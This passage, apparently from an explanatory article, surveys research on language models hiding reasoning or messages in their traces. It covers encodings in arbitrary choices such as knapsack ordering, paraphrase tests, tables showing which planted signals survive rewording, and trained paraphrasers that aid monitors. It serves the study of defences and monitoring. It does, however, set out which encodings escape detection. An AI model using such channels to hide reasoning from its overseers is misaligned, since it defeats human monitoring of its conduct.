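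The knapsack task seems easier because it doesn't matter which combinations the model tries first, so the model can use that choice to record a calculation without doing its visible work any worse. GPT-5.5 got the hidden answer right 92 per cent of the time with this record and 46 per cent without it. A larger open model learned to use a code described in its prompt even when the researchers rewarded only the final answer. Schulz and colleagues point out that AI agents make many similar arbitrary choices in their work, such as what to name the variables in a program, and recommend that monitors watch these choices closely.

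These results suggest that hidden reasoning is still rare, so most alarms from an imperfect detector would probably be false. But Schulz and colleagues could afford to train only small and medium-sized models. The strongest models were given examples in their prompts instead of training. Both studies also predate the newest systems of late 2026.

### Rewording the trace as a test

Paraphrasing can test for hidden reasoning without a sentinel or a sample of innocent traces. The warden has a model reword the trace without changing its meaning, then checks whether the suspect model does worse with the new version. If it does, the original wording may have carried information that the model was using.

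Karpov reports that in 2023 Lanham and colleagues reworded between 20 and 100 per cent of the traces of a model with 175 billion parameters and found no sign of hidden reasoning. In 2025 Fabien Roger of Anthropic used a longer procedure on Claude 3.7 and also found none. He collected traces from the trained model and had another model reword them. He then fine-tuned one copy of the original, less trained model on the real traces and another on the reworded ones. If the trained model had been relying on a code in its wording, the copy trained on reworded traces should have done worse. Anwar and colleagues report that Anthropic later used this procedure to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6.

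The procedure works only if rewording removes the code and leaves everything else unchanged. Anwar and colleagues checked this on their six loan signals, using a mild paraphraser adapted from Roger's instructions and a strong one told to disrupt every possible code. The table shows how often the receiver made the right decision.

| Where the signal was | Original | Mild rewording | Strong rewording |
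|---|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two words | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Topics covered | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Interpretation of the facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mild rewording removed only one signal completely. Strong rewording weakened all the signals in layout and wording but hardly affected the two in the content, because a paraphraser that keeps the meaning also keeps any signal that is part of it.

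In a sample of 600 summaries, a model judged that the strong paraphraser had also changed or lost relevant information in 16 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the mild one. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount.

Either result of the test is therefore hard to interpret. If accuracy stays the same, the trace may contain no code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing. If accuracy falls, the paraphraser may have removed a code or spoiled the reasoning. Roger's procedure adds another uncertainty, because the fine-tuned copy may never learn to use a code that the trained model relied on. But the researchers planted the loan signals, and codes that arise by accident during training may be easier to destroy.

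In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) hid short messages, usually four to six bits, in a model's habits of reasoning and found a related weakness. The table shows how many complete messages a receiver recovered after ordinary rewording, and compares this method with a similar one based on particular phrases. Each range covers four open models.

| Subject of the trace | Message in reasoning habits | Message in phrases |
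|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30–86% | 12–78% |
| Science | 89–99% | 76–90% |

Rewording lowered the recovery rate much more when the paraphraser knew which habit to remove. For three of the models, this targeted rewording cut the rate on science questions from 89–99 per cent to 20–41 per cent. Zhou and May didn't test whether a detector could tell these traces from ordinary ones.

The hidden messages were also unrelated to the question the model was answering. When a model had to answer from the original, encoded or reworded trace, its accuracy differed by only about one percentage point across the three. A paraphrase test that measures answer accuracy would miss such a message even if rewording destroyed it.

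A paraphraser can also help a monitor by turning a code into readable text. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword the coin-flip traces so that they were more useful to the sentinel but left the receiver's answers unchanged. The sentinel's gain rose from 3.5 to 48 points, close to the receiver's 51, and the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. A paraphraser that wasn't trained to reduce the gap left it at 0.91.
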